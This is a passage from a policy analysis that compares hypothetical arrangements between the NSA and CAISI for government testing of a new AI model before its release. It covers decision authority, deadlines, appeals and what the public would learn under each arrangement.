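The NSA's finding stands because its director makes the determination and does not have to consult CAISI. The developer still decides about the release, which may go ahead on 31 March or earlier.

If the developer follows the voluntary framework, the government may keep the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. If the government takes all 30, the partners get the model on the day of the public release and have no time to repair their systems first. To give them two weeks, the developer would have to postpone the launch unless the government finished by 17 March, two days after the NSA's finding.

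Officials would need another legal power to stop the release. In June they used export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. The defence secretary would therefore have to persuade the Commerce Secretary, whose experts had just approved the model, or go to the President. The dispute would stall there, because the order sets no procedure or deadline for resolving it.

The public might learn nothing, because the threshold is secret and CAISI has published no assessment of a new American model since the June halt. Outsiders might see a postponed launch and read anonymous accounts of why.

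#### Under co-directors

Suppose CAISI and the NSA's testers form one office with two directors. Both must sign its findings, testing is still voluntary, and the charter has no tie-breaker, as in the first agreement on spy satellites. The directors meet on 16 March with all the results. They may realise their teams answered different questions, and agree that the partners should get the model two weeks before everyone else. This is the best outcome any of the three arrangements offers, and it is more likely if the directors know each other well.

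The rule for what happens when the two directors cannot agree would matter more than their equal rank. If the office only gives advice, a deadlock means it has no finding and the developer may release the model on 31 March, which favours the director from CAISI. If a law required the office's approval, a deadlock would favour the director from the NSA, who could block the model by not signing.

A charter could set deadlines, for example 22 March for the two departments' secretaries and 27 March for an official named by the President. That would leave the developer four days to change its plans. The public would learn nothing before then, because a joint statement needs both signatures. The charter could allow each director to publish a short unclassified opinion, but that might make the directors less willing to compromise.

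#### Under a civilian lead with an NSA deputy

In this version, CAISI's director runs the office and an NSA official is the deputy. The deputy objects in writing on 16 March. The director considers the objection and decides by 20 March, perhaps recommending release with closer monitoring of users who ask about hacking. The developer receives the decision eleven days before the launch.

The deputy could complain to the NSA's director, who could ask the defence secretary to take the matter to the President. The armed forces had a similar route of appeal against the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The model could be released during an appeal unless the charter suspended the decision. If the charter did suspend it, the NSA could delay a model by appealing, so the President would need a deadline for ruling.

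The most likely obstacle comes earlier, when the director needs to see the NSA's evidence to judge it. The agency may refuse to reveal the tasks in its test. The director would then have to accept the deputy's word or overrule an objection without understanding it. A deputy who expects to return to the NSA would find it hard to press the agency for more. The charter should therefore guarantee the director's clearance and access before the first model arrives.

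The public would probably learn more under this arrangement than under the other two. The director could publish a summary and mention that the deputy had objected. The NSA could still classify the reasons, so readers would know that the experts disagreed but not about what.

Two of the real proposals would settle the case without joint leadership. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, and the review could last until 30 April despite CAISI's favourable finding. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model on 31 March and would publish CAISI's finding. The public would see the NSA's result only if CAISI had included it in its evaluation and the NSA had agreed to declassify it.
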